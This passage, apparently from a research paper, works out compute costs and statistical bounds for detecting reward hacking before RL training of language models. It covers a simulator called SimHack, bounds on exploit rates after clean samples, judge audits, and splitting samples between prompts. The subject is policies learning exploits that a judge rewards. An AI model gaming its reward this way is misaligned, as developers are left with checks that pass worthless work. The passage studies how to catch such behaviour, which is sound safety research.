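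How much this costs depends on the share of a run's compute that goes into generation. If that share is $g$, the initial sampling costs about $20.6\,g$ runs, and the break-even rises from 2.7 to

$$M = 2.7 + 20.6\,g.$$

This gives 5 recipes if generation takes 10% of the compute, 8 if it takes 25%, and 13 if it takes half. Sampling in one large batch is probably faster than generating a little at every training step, which would lower these numbers. Fitting the simulator also requires starting probabilities for the small model, which would raise them somewhat.

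However, one real run per recipe is a weak alternative. In the accuracy test, SimHack's forecasts were more accurate than those from five real runs, which took about 245 A100 hours per recipe. Compared with five real runs, SimHack breaks even on compute with the first recipe if the initial sampling is left out, and by the fifth even if generation accounts for all of a run's compute.

The second coding environment used less initial sampling, with 256 samples for each of 950 problems. This generated as much output as 2.4 of the environment's longer runs. The five reference runs used about as much compute as 1.6 runs of the larger model, so the break-even point is at most four recipes. But testing a single recipe there doesn't show that 256 samples per problem are enough.

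### What zero observed exploits means

Suppose a developer samples the starting policy and finds no exploits. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result in $N$ independent samples is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 4,000 samples, the bound is about 7.5 in 10,000. With 256 responses per step and a judge that accepts every exploit, that bound gives an average of at most 0.19 rewarded exploits per step.

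In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, which lasted 300 steps, no pattern that started below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step took hold. A pattern at that level would appear at least 30 times in 4,000 samples on average, so a developer would almost certainly see it. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that none of the listed patterns will take hold within 300 steps.

A clean result is much weaker evidence about a run ten times as long. At 0.19 rewarded exploits per step, a policy would collect about 58 in 300 steps and about 575 in 3,000. In the main runs, patterns took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded exploits. The study's timing formula predicts onset at roughly step 1,550, although this extrapolates to a tenth of the lowest exposure in its data.

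The sample therefore has to grow with the planned run. If the exploit rate stayed constant, a clean sample would have to be at least 1.3% as large as the run to keep the expected number of rewarded exploits below 234. But training makes a pattern more common before onset, and the first patterns to take hold were rewarded at up to 3.4 times their starting rate. Allowing for this raises the requirement to about 4.4%, or 3,400 samples for a run of 300 steps and 34,000 for one of 3,000. These are rough numbers from one small policy, and a pattern that spread faster would require a larger sample.

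A clean sample can reveal little about rare patterns. Before seeding, the policy in the same study wrote 19 worthless responses of the listed kinds in 174,760 samples, a natural rate of about one in 9,200. A sample of 4,000 would contain none about 65% of the time, and the developer could then conclude only that the rate was probably below 7.5 in 10,000, about seven times the natural rate. The developer would need about 27,600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

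Missing them would probably have done little harm here, because at this rate even a 3,000-step run would produce only about 83 such responses, far below 234. Lyu and colleagues found five in one 300-step run without seeding.

If the judge rejects a string on all 471 problems, the string's true acceptance rate is probably below 0.64%. A policy that wrote only that string would then earn at most 1.6 rewards per step, which is below 1.92. The audit takes 471 judge calls and no samples from the policy, but the result applies only to that exact string.

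Clean training runs are much weaker evidence if the developer records only whether exploitation occurred. After three clean runs, the upper bound on the chance of exploitation in another run is 63%, and after ten it is still 26%. For the six clean runs against xVerify-0.5B-I, the bound is 39%. This judge's very low acceptance rates in the audit are a better reason to trust it against the listed patterns.

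### Dividing a fixed budget

The $3/N$ rule assumes independent samples, but responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. In the extreme case, the policy always writes an exploit on some prompts and never on others. Repeated samples of a prompt then add no information, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The table shows the upper bounds that four published designs would give after finding no exploits:

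| Study | Prompts × samples | Exploit rate if samples are independent | Share of prompts in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 250 × 16 | 750 per million | 1.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 500 × 1,024 | 5.9 per million | 0.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | 992 × 1,024 | 2.9 per million | 0.3% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 128 × 8,192 | 2.9 per million | 2.3% |

Real policies fall somewhere between these columns. In the extreme case, a clean sample of 16 responses to each of 250 prompts would still be consistent with up to 3.0 rewarded exploits per step, enough for exploitation within 300 steps. Sampling 4,000 different prompts once each would generate the same number of responses and avoid this problem. A developer looking for rare exploits should therefore add prompts before adding samples per prompt.

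By contrast, a best-of-n curve needs at least n samples for every prompt. Aouad and colleagues used so few prompts because they wanted curves up to n = 8,192. If n = 64 is enough, the 512,000 responses used for γ could cover 8,000 prompts instead of 500. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this would improve the forecast, but their best-of-64 results give little reason to draw 1,024 samples per prompt.

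More samples per prompt can also help show which of two patterns is more common when their rates are close. Lyu and colleagues usually took 16 samples per problem, but 32 when two seeded patterns had similar propensities. In one of these starting policies, the measured rates were 1.4% and 1.87%. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors with 4,000 independent samples and about 2.3 with 8,000. A developer could start with the smaller sample and add more, preferably from new prompts, only if the most common patterns have similar rates.

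The accuracy of probes that involve training depends on the number of seeds. Even five real runs per recipe gave noisier onset forecasts than SimHack, and a developer who can do only one or two should expect larger errors. Ten runs of the small model take about as much compute as three of the large one, so small runs are the better choice if the small model also learns the exploit.

Human labels should go to the responses the judge ranks highest, spread across as many different prompts as possible. A label on a new prompt usually improves the estimate more than a second label on the same response, because it averages out differences between prompts as well as labeler error.
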